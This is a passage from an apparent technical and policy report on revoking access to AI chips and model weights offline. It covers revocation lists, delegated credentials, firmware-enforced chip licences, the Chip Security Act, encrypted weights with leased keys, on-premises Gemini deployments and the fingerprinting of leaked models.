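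A revocation list for one AI company would be small. With 10,000 revoked credentials, each identified by a 32-byte hash, it would take up 320 kilobytes. Keeping the list small is harder for the web, which had over 900 million valid certificates and over 8 million revoked ones in November 2024 (Schanck, 2025, *Clubcards for the WebPKI*).

CRLite, the system that Firefox uses, compresses these revocations into a file that each browser can store. Mozilla's *Introducing CRLite* (2020) reported that CRLite could shrink 300 megabytes of revocation data to 1 megabyte. The original version used Bloom filters, which are rows of bits that all start at 0. To add a serial number, the issuer hashes it in several ways to get several positions in the row, then sets the bits there to 1. To check a serial number, the browser hashes it in the same way. If any of the bits at those positions is 0, the number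 is definitely not in the filter. If all are 1, it probably is, but other entries may have set those bits.

On its own, such a filter would wrongly reject some valid certificates. CRLite corrects the errors with further filters. Suppose an issuer has 10,000 revoked credentials and a million valid ones, and that each filter wrongly matches 1% of the credentials it doesn't contain. The first filter contains the revoked credentials but also matches about 10,000 valid ones. The second contains those 10,000 but also matches about 100 of the revoked credentials, which go into a third. The process continues until no errors remain.

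This works only if whoever builds the filters knows every valid credential, because an unknown one could match by accident. For the web, CRLite collects certificates from public logs and internet scans. An AI company could use its own records of the credentials it has issued. A verifier still can't use the file to check whether a credential issued after the file was built has been revoked.

Schanck's newer data structure, the clubcard, makes the files smaller. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) gives representative sizes of 6.7 megabytes for the full file and 26.8 kilobytes for an update every six hours. Mozilla puts total traffic higher, at 300 kilobytes a day. The full file needs only about one byte per revoked certificate. A technician could carry it into a disconnected building on any storage device, so file size rarely delays a revocation.

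Expiry helps keep revocation lists short because an issuer can delete an entry once the credential expires. If the issuer revokes 100 credentials a day, it needs at most 3,000 entries with 30-day credentials and 36,500 with one-year credentials. Schanck (2025), in *CRLite*, expects shorter-lived web certificates to reduce Firefox's downloads of revocation data for this reason.

A status list uses one bit per credential to record whether the issuer has revoked it. Each credential includes its position in the list, and to revoke a credential, the issuer changes the bit at that position. A list of a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published a specification for such lists in May 2025.

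Verifiers can get revocation lists from parties other than the issuer. In *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity*, participants pass revocations to one another, and each participant stores the public keys of the issuers it trusts and accepts and forwards only their revocations. The issuer signs them, so an untrusted courier can't forge one. If the issuer numbers its lists in sequence, a site that has lists 6 and 8 can tell that it is missing 7, but not whether the issuer has since published list 9.

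### Delegation and withheld notices

A holder may want to pass on part of its access. In Deochake's design, each child credential depends on one parent, so revoking the parent always cuts off the child. Other systems let several people support the same request, so revoking one person's credential may not be enough to block it.

*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) describes a working JavaScript system of this kind that evaluates requests without a server. Suppose a contractor wants to run jobs at site 3. The contractor signs a request, the team leader signs a statement vouching for it, and the laboratory's director signs another vouching for the team leader's statement. The contractor presents all three to the site, which stores a rule that it trusts the director to grant permission to run and fine-tune models.

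The site first discards any statement that has a bad signature, then any that its author has revoked. It then looks for an unbroken chain from someone it trusts to the contractor's request, and grants only the permissions that appear at every step. If the team leader vouched for running and fine-tuning models but the director vouched only for running them, the contractor can only run them. The site never combines permissions from different chains.

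*SoK* points out that an offline verifier normally needs the issuer's public key and the structure of its credentials in advance. Vouchsafe reduces what the site has to fetch before it goes offline. It includes the author's public key in every statement, so the site needs to store only the identities it trusts and what it trusts them for.

Only the author of a Vouchsafe statement can revoke it, by signing another statement. If the director revokes the statement that vouched for the team leader's statement, the chain breaks and the site refuses the contractor. But if the site also trusts a deputy director who vouched for the same request, the contractor can still get in through the deputy director's chain, so the laboratory has to break every chain to cut the contractor off.

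A stronger statement, called a burn, permanently cancels everything its author has ever signed. Nobody can burn another person's identity, which prevents abuse, but an owner whose key is stolen can't burn their own identity if they have no copy of the key left.

This works only if the site has the revocation, and a revoked contractor won't supply it. Kuri calls the site's method "proof of omission" because it treats a statement as valid when no revocation of it is present. The name is misleading, since a revocation may be missing only because someone has blocked it.

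Kuri acknowledges that an attacker can suppress or delay revocations, but argues that this can't create access beyond what people had already granted. This is true for a single revoked statement, but not when someone has stolen the director's key and blocks the burn. The thief can then sign new statements for anyone, up to the limit of what the site trusts the director to grant.

Vouchsafe's rules also ignore time, so a blocked revocation might never take effect. Kuri lets each application decide whether to remove expired statements before it evaluates a request. Removal should be mandatory when the request is for access to AI chips or models.

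The system makes disputes easier to settle. Any two sites with the same statements and rules reach the same decision, so an auditor can later repeat the check and see whether site 3 had the revocation when it accepted the contractor.

### What a status lookup reveals

Checking whether a credential is still valid can reveal who is using it. Suppose a drug company rents chips in several data centres, and each data centre checks the company's credential with the issuer before every job. The issuer can then see where and when the company runs jobs, and perhaps guess when it is preparing a new product. Anyone watching the network may learn some of this from the timing of the requests.

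Downloading the whole list hides from the issuer which credential the verifier is checking, because the request is the same for every credential. Firefox's local check doesn't reveal a user's browsing to anyone, including Mozilla. However, a verifier that uses a status list still learns the credential's position in it. Two data centres that compare records could use that position to link the company's jobs, even if the credential showed each of them nothing else about the company.

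Herbke and colleagues designed ShadowPath to hide the position from the verifier as well. The holder looks up its own status and proves the result:

1. The issuer keeps a registry with about a quadrillion positions, almost all of them empty. Each credential has a secret position, and the issuer revokes it by writing a fingerprint of the credential there.
2. The issuer regularly publishes the state of the registry and a short value called a root. In one version, it computes the root by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value remains. Any change to an entry changes the root.
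3. The holder downloads the published state, which is the same for everyone.
4. The verifier chooses a root and sends a random number. The holder returns a zero-knowledge proof that its position under that root is empty or contains a different fingerprint. The proof includes the random number, so nobody can reuse it.

On a desktop computer, the holder needed 0.37 seconds to produce a proof and the verifier needed 3.7 milliseconds to check it. Herbke and colleagues also tried a registry with 1,024 branches at each level instead of two. This reduced the number of levels from 50 to 5, but each level took much more work to prove, so producing a proof took 2.1 seconds. This slower version took about three seconds on two recent phones. They did not test the two-branch version on phones.

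This privacy requires the holder to download more data than an ordinary list would. In the version with 1,024 branches, the full state for 100,000 revocations took 94 megabytes, or 38 after compression. That is over 900 bytes per revocation before compression, compared with about one byte in CRLite. Updates are small, at 1,385 bytes for five new revocations, but a holder who has lost the earlier data must download everything again.

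ShadowPath doesn't protect a holder if the issuer and the verifier share their records, because the issuer learns the credential's hidden identifier when issuing the credential. OpenAI and Anthropic control both issuing and verification in their restricted programmes, so the design would hide little from them. It would be more useful where independent data centres check credentials from a regulator or chip maker. Hiding the credential's position also doesn't help if the credential shows the holder's name.

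ShadowPath also does not make revocations arrive sooner. The verifier needs an authentic and recent root, and Herbke and colleagues note that an offline verifier has no trusted source for one. They suggest delivering it through a separate channel but did not test this. A technician could bring site 3 a new root every midnight, but for the next 24 hours a proof would show only that the credential was valid at midnight.

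## Licences enforced by the AI chip

In the laboratory example, the verifiers are ordinary machines that the laboratory owns, so a dishonest laboratory could turn back their clocks or delete their checks. Offline licensing moves the check into the AI chip. The chip works only while it has an unspent allowance from a signed licence, and the issuer revokes access by refusing to sign the next licence.

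*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a simple version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions. Petrie did not build the design.

### How the chip checks a licence

A licence in this design is a small file. It contains a device ID that identifies one chip, a licence ID that increases with each new licence, and an allowance in clock cycles, which are the ticks of the signal that paces the chip's circuits. A regulator issues the licence and signs the whole file.

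Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

In the laboratory's units, that is about 163 chip-hours. The chip handles the licence as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and refuses to run an altered version. This check is called secure boot. The chip also stores a minimum version number that can only go up, so the owner can't return to older firmware that lacks the licensing code.
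2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It accepts one only if the device ID matches, the licence ID is higher than any it has accepted before, the allowance is a sensible number, and the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If there is no such licence, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If there is one, the chip permanently records the licence ID and then adds the allowance to its usage meter.
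5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The two actions in step 4 are ordered so that, if the power fails between them, the owner loses a licence instead of getting one that still works after a restart.

The owner of a disconnected cluster can collect the chips' device IDs, email them to the regulator from another computer, and bring the licences to the cluster on a storage device. Petrie suggests that manufacturers could distribute licences but should not decide who gets them, because they have a commercial interest in the decision. Manufacturers would still have considerable power over the system, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware and a manufacturer could sign new firmware that trusts a different key. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models how institutions might govern AI agents, identifies the governing authority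 for such licences as whoever holds the signing key that the chip trusts.

All of this depends on the chip resisting physical tampering, which Petrie does not expect a firmware update alone to ensure.

### Reuse, copying and stockpiling

If the chip kept no record of past licences, the same licence file could be reused forever. Storing only the highest licence ID accepted takes less memory than storing a full list of spent licences, but licences must then be used in order. A chip that has accepted licence 12 will never accept licence 11, even if licence 11 is genuine and unused.

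The device ID stops the owner from using the same licence file on thousands of chips, just as naming one site in a token stops other sites from accepting it. As with those tokens, the drawback is that allowances can't move between chips. If a chip breaks down on its first day, the other 5.8 days of its licence are useless unless the regulator issues a replacement.

Stockpiling is harder to prevent because honest owners need spare licences too. Suppose the regulator gives each of site 3's 20 chips four licences at a time and decides to revoke access just after a delivery. The chips can keep running for another 27 days, supplying about 13,000 chip-hours. A credential with a 30-day lifetime would allow a similar amount, 14,400 chip-hours, but only within those 30 days. The licences have no deadline, so an owner could switch the chips off, store the unused licences and start again a year later.

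Petrie proposes that the regulator should issue more licences to a chip only after receiving an attestation from it that it has used its earlier ones. This limits an owner's stockpile to one batch of licences, but the regulator can't recall a batch that the owner already has.

Any allowance left on the meter disappears when the chip loses power. If an owner restarts a chip two days into the example licence, the remaining 4.8 days are gone. Saving the unused allowance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't restore from a backup.

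Petrie also describes a version for chips with no spare secure memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number, the owner sends the number to the regulator, and the regulator signs a licence for it. Old licences then fail, and owners can't stockpile new ones, because the regulator can't sign for a number the chip hasn't generated yet.

This version is less convenient for the hospital research centre with the disconnected cluster. After a power cut, a technician would have to carry the chips' requests out of the building and bring the answers back before work could resume. Petrie's main design would let the hospital keep spare licences on site, but spare licences would also let a revoked owner keep computing through an emergency halt.

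### How write-once memory limits revocation

A chip can permanently record past licences with eFuses, microscopic links that it can blow once and never restore. If the chip blows one fuse per licence, the count can only rise. Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, and public documents do not show how many Nvidia's H100 AI chip has.

With 100 fuses and a service life of five years, each licence has to last about 18 days (1,825 ÷ 100). The table extends this calculation to other numbers of fuses. The last column assumes that the owner has one new licence in use and one spare when the regulator stops issuing licences.

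| Spare fuses | Length of each licence | Cycles per licence at 1.7 GHz | Longest continued use after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days | 8.9 × 10^15 | 122 days |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10^15 | 37 days |
| 268 | 6.8 days | 1.0 × 10^15 | 14 days |
| 2,000 | 22 hours | 1.3 × 10^14 | 44 hours |

A regulator that wants to cut off chips quickly therefore needs more fuses. Petrie suggests making allowances larger when fuses are scarce, which saves fuses but slows revocation.

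Restarts make the shortage worse, because each one discards the current allowance and uses up a new licence. If a chip with 100 fuses restarts every two weeks, its licences will run out after 1,400 days, or 3.8 years, instead of the intended five. The manufacturer would then have to let the chip stop for good or switch it to fresh requests.

Chips designed for licensing could avoid the shortage. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" throughout a new chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Each block has a meter that starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls with each operation. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the transistor count of a chip the size of the H100, which has 80 billion.

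The main version of this design uses random numbers and needs no fuses. In a variant without random numbers, each block blows one fuse per licence, and Petrie calculates that 2,000 fuses would be enough for daily licences over five years.

The number of licences could become a problem. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. The issuer would have to produce two billion licences a day, while the issuers of web certificates sign tens of millions of certificates a day. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or carry the data by hand. Fewer licences would then be needed, but a revoked chip would keep running for longer.

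### Cycles, time and operations

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any licensing system into a licence, a meter, and a way to slow or stop the chip. Instead of clock cycles, the meter could count time, energy, arithmetic operations, or data sent to memory or other chips.

| Unit | What the chip must have | When the chip is on but waiting for data | What the count shows |
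|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | A cycle counter | The allowance falls | Roughly how long the chip ran |
| Calendar time | A clock that the owner can't set back | The allowance falls | Only that the period has passed |
| Arithmetic operations | Counters on the arithmetic circuits | The allowance stays the same | How much arithmetic the chip did |

Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track running time closely enough for a regulation meant to switch chips on or off. They don't measure time exactly. If the owner slows the chip to 1.2 billion cycles a second, the example licence lasts 9.6 days instead of 6.8, although the chip does less work each day.

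Calendar time is the only one of the three units that sets a deadline. A licence valid until 31 October ends then, even if the chip has been unused since September. Enforcing that date requires a trustworthy clock.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences that count operations, with a trusted authority controlling renewal. Of the units a licence could count, operations are closest to what AI laws measure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

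An operation count from one chip is still weak evidence of the size of a training run. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second. In 6.8 days it can do about 5.9 × 10^20, so 17,000 such chips could together reach the EU threshold within the term of one example licence. Each chip's meter would show the same count if the chips were running 17,000 unrelated small jobs. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator would need records of which results went into which model.

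None of these units reveals the purpose of a computation. A chip does much the same arithmetic when it trains a model to design medicines as when it trains one to write malicious software. Heavy traffic between chips suggests a large training run, but detecting training, even perfectly, would not show what the model is for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. These results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who disguise their work.

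A regulator could instead approve each computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more fine-grained operating licence, in which the chip runs a job only if the verifier has signed it. The paper warns that verifiers may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. Under Petrie's simpler scheme, the regulator can ask about purpose on the application form, but the chip cannot check the answer.

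### Discretionary licences and fixed rules

A regulator that signs a separate licence for each chip can cut off one company while leaving its competitors' chips running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) compares such discretionary licences with rules that apply to every chip alike. It proposes FlexHEG, a system that would put an AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor would monitor all of the AI chip's inputs and outputs and could block them.

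A fixed rule might stop any training run that exceeds a set number of operations. Whoever writes the rule can't easily use it against a particular company. However, the processor can enforce it only with information available on the chip, so such a rule would have no effect if inspectors found that a company had broken a regulation elsewhere.

A regulator can use that outside information when making decisions about operating licences. It might require a licence only for large training runs, grant it after an audit, and refuse to renew it after a violation. Petrie and colleagues argue that refusing renewal is the only reliable way to shut down a chip remotely, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to stop.

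Rules enforced by the chip can still give outside parties control over it. FlexHEG chips might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working, so the authority that issues updates could change the rules for every chip. A rule that chips must operate in an approved country also gives power to whoever runs the servers that check their location. If a chip identifies itself when it contacts those servers, the operator can disable it by not answering.

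Petrie and colleagues propose limiting this power with a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip without a current licence could still run permitted computations, which might include any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, or models that authorities have signed as safe. If its licence lapsed, the hospital could still run an approved diagnostic model but not train a new one.

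The baseline protects owners from arbitrary revocation, but it would be difficult to correct because it is designed to keep working when the owner has no licence and installs no updates. A bug in it could remain for the life of the chip. If researchers later discovered that an approved model was dangerous, regulators could not reliably withdraw their approval from chips already in use.

In another variant, a company commits its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and can't cancel early. This way, two rival developers could each accept a limit on training if the other did the same, without giving a regulator power over either.

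FlexHEG's extra processor can record more than a cycle counter can, including which data and methods went into a model, but it can't establish the purpose of the work or who ultimately benefits from it. It may also fail to detect that the model being trained is only one part of a larger system assembled elsewhere.

### Prototypes and feasibility ratings

Many of the parts of a licensing system already exist in products. According to Nvidia's documentation, which Petrie cites, the H100 has secure boot and protection against old firmware, and can sign attestations and count its operations. The closest commercial product to a full licensing system is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of their chips, as O'Gara and colleagues note. Intel's product shows that a company can sell chips with licensed features, but not that such a lock would stop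 a government or a well-funded smuggler.

There is no public evidence that anyone has combined these parts into a working offline-licensing system for AI chips. In April 2026, Ansari classified on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as plausible but lacking working prototypes.

Ansari reached these ratings by reviewing research and policy proposals from 2022 to 2026 and sorting the mechanisms into 20 types. The ratings use a simplified form of technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from a basic concept to a proven product. "Currently deployable" covers levels 7 to 9, "near-term" 4 to 6, "requires R&D" 2 and 3, and "speculative" 1. When sources conflicted, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

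| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the circuits | Requires R&D |
| Signed licences with attestation | Near-term if built on existing commercial security features; requires R&D to withstand determined adversaries |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
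| Licensing of large training runs | Reporting is currently deployable; enforcement by hardware requires R&D |

These are one researcher's judgements of published work, so they could miss a prototype a manufacturer has kept secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates approving individual workloads as "Medium" and estimates that it would take two to five years. O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They say research on AI chip licensing is at an early stage, and ask how a licence check could work reliably across hundreds of thousands of chips.

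The time estimates vary because they refer to different products. Petrie estimates that a firmware proof of concept might take three months and a more robust version six, but calls this rough because manufacturers don't publish the necessary chip details. Ansari relays an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop new hardware, plus four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Firmware could arrive sooner and reach chips that customers already own, but it would offer weaker protection.

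### The case for licensing chips

Supporters want licensing mainly because export controls take effect when a chip is sold. A US company may need permission to ship a chip to Malaysia, but the permission doesn't show whether someone later sends the chip to China. With offline licensing, a smuggler would have to deceive the regulator again at every renewal, and stolen chips would stop working once their licences expired. If an inspection found 500 chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them.

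US prosecutors have brought criminal cases over chip smuggling. A June 2026 letter to Nvidia on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites these cases as grounds for questioning the company's compliance. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Nvidia has called the diversion of controlled products insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. If Nvidia is right, licensing would be less beneficial, though it would still help against theft.

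Licences might also let governments halt dangerous AI development in an emergency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls them a pause button that would work on chips already in customers' hands, but the pause would take effect with a delay. With 100 fuses per chip and one spare licence per owner, the last chips would stop 37 days after the regulator acted if their owners ran them continuously, and later if they didn't. Older chips without the mechanism would keep running.

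Petrie suggests that governments could, in return, let manufacturers sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. O'Gara and colleagues expect governments to demand very high confidence before relaxing existing controls, but think that licensing could reduce the need to extend them to more countries.

### Objections to remote disablement

In August 2025 Nvidia said that its products had no backdoors for remote access or control, and that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). The company argues that any hidden way to control a chip is a weakness that attackers could find. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* applies this argument to mandatory security mechanisms. An attacker who found a flaw in such a mechanism might disable chips in American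 government systems or critical infrastructure, because manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad.

This objection applies most directly to a chip that obeys an incoming command to stop. Offline licensing uses no such command, and a regulator could publish the whole design, so it would not have to be a secret backdoor. But a fault at the issuer could still stop every chip that ran out of licences before engineers fixed the fault, and the effect on the chips' owners would be much the same as that of a stop command.

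The larger problem for buyers in other countries is dependence on the regulator. Ansari argues that the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept the leverage that one authority would gain from being able to switch off chips. A foreign hospital with 18-day licences would need the regulator to renew its approval about 20 times a year. Sharing the power among several countries might reassure buyers, but researchers have only outlined how that could work.

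### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on this subject, would require AI chips to be tracked but would not require operating licences. As Infobae explains, it could reveal that a chip was in the wrong country but would not switch it off. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, had earlier planned a broader bill. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, that bill would have directed regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting.

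The bill has become more flexible since its introduction in May 2025. The Senate text published by the US Congress gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee also counted on-site audits and company certifications as security mechanisms. By June 2026, a text before the House Rules Committee (2026) allowed a year and called for reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip.

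The strictest option is a ping, in which a server sends the chip a random number and times its signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A late answer doesn't prove the chip is farther away, because the owner could have delayed it. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A disconnected chip can't answer, so the hospital's cluster would need audits instead.

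In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account is the only evidence. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

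Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025, gives some support to Foster's view. It lets customers monitor their chips and can report which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI to use the software, so that the US Commerce Department could audit the location and identity of their chips. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It is already deployed, but Nvidia has not presented it as a way to disable chips.

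In November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep the act in the final package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package, so the act was not law.

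The Senate bill would also direct the Commerce and Defense Departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of covered chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. That study could lead to measures beyond tracking. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced chips and make each chip verify its licence before connecting.

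## Controlling a model copy on the holder's machines

A chip licence can stop a chip, but it doesn't control which models people run on other chips. If an electricity company with an isolated control network lets its chip licences lapse, it can move its AI model to older chips that need no licence. To end access to the model, a developer needs some control over the copy itself.

### Hosted models and delivered weights

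A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Running the model mostly means multiplying inputs by these numbers. When the developer hosts the model, its servers compute every answer, so if the developer cancels a customer's credential, the customer keeps the old answers but gets no new ones.

Once the electricity company has a readable copy of the weights, it can run the model without the developer. Cancelling the company's download credential prevents another download but doesn't affect the copy it already has. A licence check in the accompanying program doesn't help either, because the company's engineers could load the weights into another program.

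The developer can require the holder by contract to delete the weights. The holder can show an inspector an empty disk, but it can't prove that nobody kept a backup. A readable copy can also run on any number of machines for any length of time.

### Encrypted weights and a leased key

The usual remedy is to give the holder only an encrypted copy of the weights, which can't be used without a key, often 32 bytes long. The developer then has to control that key instead of a file of several hundred gigabytes. This is difficult because the holder's machine needs the key to run the model, but the holder must not be able to read the key.

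Confidential computing addresses this with chips that protect a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. With such chips, the electricity company could receive and run the model as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file, on a disk if necessary.
2. The company starts the developer's software in protected memory. The software generates a pair of linked keys and keeps the private one there.
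3. The processor signs an attestation that contains a hash of the software, the new public key and a random number from the developer.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. It then encrypts the weight key so that only the holder of the new private key can read it, and sends it with a lease, which is a signed permission to run the model until a certain date.
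5. The software recovers the weight key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.
6. If no renewal arrives before the lease ends, the software erases the key and the readable weights. The company still has the encrypted file but can't open it.

The hash prevents the company from running an altered program that would save the readable weights to disk. The public key has to be inside the attestation because otherwise the company could attest an approved program and then request the weight key under its own public key.

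| Step | What it assumes | Can it run without the issuer? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | The developer keeps its own copy of the key secret | The developer does this in advance |
| Attesting | Nobody has extracted the processor's signing key, and the approved software doesn't leak the weights | Yes, once the machine has the developer's random number |
| Releasing the key | The developer knows which processors and software versions are still safe | No, but a courier can carry the messages |
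| Running the model | The owner can't read protected memory | Yes |
| Renewing the lease | The owner can't forge a renewal or turn back the clock | No, unless the developer supplied renewals in advance |
| Deleting the key | The owner can't restore a usable copy | Yes |

A power cut complicates the last step because protected memory loses its contents. The company could repeat the attestation, but a technician might have to carry messages in and out before the model worked again. Alternatively, the processor can seal the weight key by encrypting it with a secret that only the same processor and software can use. The company can then restart the model by itself. But the company can also back up the sealed key and restore it after the software has erased the original, so the software has to check whether the lease has expired, using a clock or counter that the owner can't reset.

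If all of this works, the lease limits how long the holder can keep running the model after the developer decides not to renew. A server with eight AI chips and a new seven-day lease can supply at most 8 × 168 = 1,344 more chip-hours. But protected hardware has known weaknesses, including leaks through timing and power consumption, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that AI hardware may have to withstand physical attacks by states.

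A break would also do more damage here than in chip licensing. A smuggler who defeats the licence check on one chip gains the use of only that chip, but someone who extracts the weights from one server can give the model to anyone, and leases would then no longer control who can use it.

Petrie and colleagues suggest stronger protection in their FlexHEG proposal for sealed AI chips. The chip's guarantee processor would encrypt weights before they left the device, and might allow only certain other devices to decrypt them. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the keys and could also disable the chip permanently. By design, nobody could trigger this circuit remotely, so a developer couldn't use it to revoke access.

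Revocation would defeat the purpose of one proposed use of FlexHEG devices. A state with a leading AI model could reassure a rival by placing the model on the rival's FlexHEG devices. The rival would have private access that nobody could withdraw, but could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. If the access were leased instead, the first state could cut off the rival in a crisis, when the rival would most need the reassurance.

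### Gemini on customers' premises

Google sells access to its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a form of its cloud platform that runs in customers' own buildings. One version stays connected to Google, and the other is air-gapped, with no link to outside networks. Google's public documents describe a technical way for the connected version to lose access, but none for the air-gapped one.

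The connected version entered public preview in September 2025. The customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and a Google technician installs the software on site. Google aims, among other things, to protect the model weights while they are in use, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, which are complete software systems inside protected memory. Remote attestation maintains a heartbeat between the server and Google, and Google Cloud states that the virtual machines shut down if the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes.

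Google presents this as a security check, not as a way to revoke access, but the server should shut down in the same way if Google deliberately stopped the heartbeat. Eight chips could do about four chip-hours of work in the 30 minutes before shutdown. A cable fault lasting longer than 30 minutes would also stop an honest customer's model.

The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud needs no heartbeat. Google advertises it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity" (Google Cloud, *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*). It runs on hardware that Google supplies (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). Google made Gemini generally available on it on 27 August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*).

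The contract for this version is stricter about Gemini than about the rest of the software. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* allow customers to license the platform's software and run it themselves, but not the generative foundation models. Google provides those only as a service, on systems operated under its own arrangements. Customers may send requests to the models but may not download any part of them, even though the models run on the customers' premises.

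The terms also require ordinary physical and digital security. Customers must limit which employees can reach the models, restrict external storage devices, keep access logs and escort visitors. If a customer breaks these rules, Google may immediately suspend that customer's use of the models. When the service ends, the customer must delete the models, including any versions it has fine-tuned on its own data.

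Google does not explain in the terms how it would carry out a suspension inside a disconnected building or check that a customer had deleted everything, and it mentions no expiring key or automatic shut-off there. Whoever operates the system for Google could presumably switch the models off on site, but only if the instruction reached them and the customer let them act on it.

Updates could provide another point of control. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how an operator downloads new software on a connected machine, carries it in on a portable drive and compares its hash with the expected one. Under Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy*, operators should install each minor version within 60 days of release, and within 120 at the latest. The policy doesn't lock out sites that miss the deadline. Google normally supports a minor version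 for a year and then stops patching it. If the old version instead stopped working on day 121, a site that received no more updates would lose access within about four months.

The cloud company Cirrascale sells Gemini on a single server and describes stronger protection. It advertises both connected and fully air-gapped use. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the model exists only in volatile memory and disappears when the power goes off (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026, reposted on another website). He said that tampering disables the machine until it goes back to a supplier. To get a new version, the customer needs a private connection to Google or a replacement server.

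These are a seller's claims, and they are hard to reconcile with Google's 30-minute rule for the connected version, which runs on similar hardware. Driggers also doesn't explain how a permanently disconnected server would get its model back after a power cut. It would need a stored copy and a key, and the protection would then depend on who controlled the key.

### Tracing a leaked copy

If readable weights do leak, the developer may still be able to tell whose copy they came from, provided it gave each customer a slightly different model. The differences work as a fingerprint. One method is to train each copy to give unusual answers to a secret set of prompts. The electricity company's copy might answer a meaningless question about a blue harbour with "walnut", while a bank's copy gives a different word. The developer records which prompts and answers belong to which customer.

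When the developer finds a suspicious model online, it sends the model the secret prompts and counts the matches for each customer. This requires query access but not the weights. The developer has to decide how many matches are enough to link the model to a customer, because an unrelated model will sometimes give the right answer by chance, and a thief can erase some fingerprints by training the stolen model further.

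Suppose each copy has 20 secret prompts. An unrelated model matches each answer 1% of the time, and after further training a stolen copy still matches 40% of the time. If these events are independent, the binomial formula gives the following error rates:

| Matches required out of 20 | Chance of detecting the stolen copy | Chance that an unrelated model matches one customer |
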